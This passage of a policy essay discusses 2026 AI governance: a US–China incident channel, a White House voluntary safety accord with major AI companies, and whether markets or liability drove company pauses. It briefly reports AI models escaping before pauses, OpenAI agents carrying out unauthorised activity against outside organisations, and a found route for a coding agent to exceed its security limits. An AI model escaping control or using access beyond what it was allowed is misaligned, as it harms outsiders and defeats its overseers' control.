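In September 2026 the United States and China nevertheless agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the U.S. statement uses "SI" and the Chinese one uses "AI". Before the November summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

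According to Bessent, Trump and Xi then agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This agreement goes beyond the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it leaves open what counts as "major", and whether an officer who approves a machine's plan in ten seconds counts as involved. Compliance would also be very hard to check from outside.

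Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on 19 November that Xi told Trump the two countries should make sure AI always remains under human control. At the time, the governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of these agreements slows AI development. An incident channel could still help each side quickly explain an escaped agent before the other mistakes it for a deliberate attack. Shared testing methods might also help the two countries agree later on what is too dangerous to build. But Xi has been promoting open-source AI, and a ban would be harder to enforce once people everywhere could download the most capable models.

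### The White House accord

At home, Trump chose what he called self-policing. On 29 September he signed a one-page accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It has four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the auditors' reports. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it imposes no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise it and names no auditors.

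AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the companies already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, and that the accord asked for less than any of them had publicly demanded. The second claim is too sweeping, given what Zuckerberg had said two weeks earlier. AI Central also suspects the companies of wanting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has made a similar accusation. Both may be right about the motive, but a rule can protect the public even if the company proposing it also hopes to profit.

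The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House met the signatories and announced deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

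None of the four layers requires a pause, so a company could meet all these dates without slowing down. The auditors may still matter, because an auditor with regular access to a company's computers could confirm to the public that a promised pause had happened. Nobody could do that in August or September. Whether auditors can do it will depend on what the companies let them see and publish, and the accord does not specify either.

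### Did the market do it?

Customers played no direct part in the pauses of 2026. The model that escaped before OpenAI's August pause was unreleased, and the one in September was a research model, so customers could not have stopped buying either. GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's own tests before it went on sale.

Most of the known victims were outsiders too. OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, The Straits Times reported. A company's chatbot users may never hear that one of its agents probed someone else's computers, and those who do may not care enough to switch.

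Customers can also miss faults in the products they use themselves. METR and Redwood found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get past its security limits and act with all of its user's permissions. By Kurzweil's argument, customers should punish this kind of fault, but finding it took researchers with access to OpenAI's internal code.

Kurzweil could answer that companies test their models because they know customers would reject a bad one, and he would probably be partly right. At the signing of the accord, Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether a company stopped out of fear of its model or of bad publicity.

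Liability seems to have played little part so far. The FTC's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies became public on 30 September, after all four decisions in the table, but the companies may have known about it earlier because it had been under way for weeks. A government task force began meeting in late October to consider whether and how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The administration's broader report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due around the start of February 2027.

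If courts make developers pay for damage to strangers, companies will have a financial reason to prevent harm that doesn't affect their customers. This would repair part of Kurzweil's argument, though it would require a law. But a company can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover, so the threat of damages deters a billion-dollar accident much better than one that could kill millions of people.
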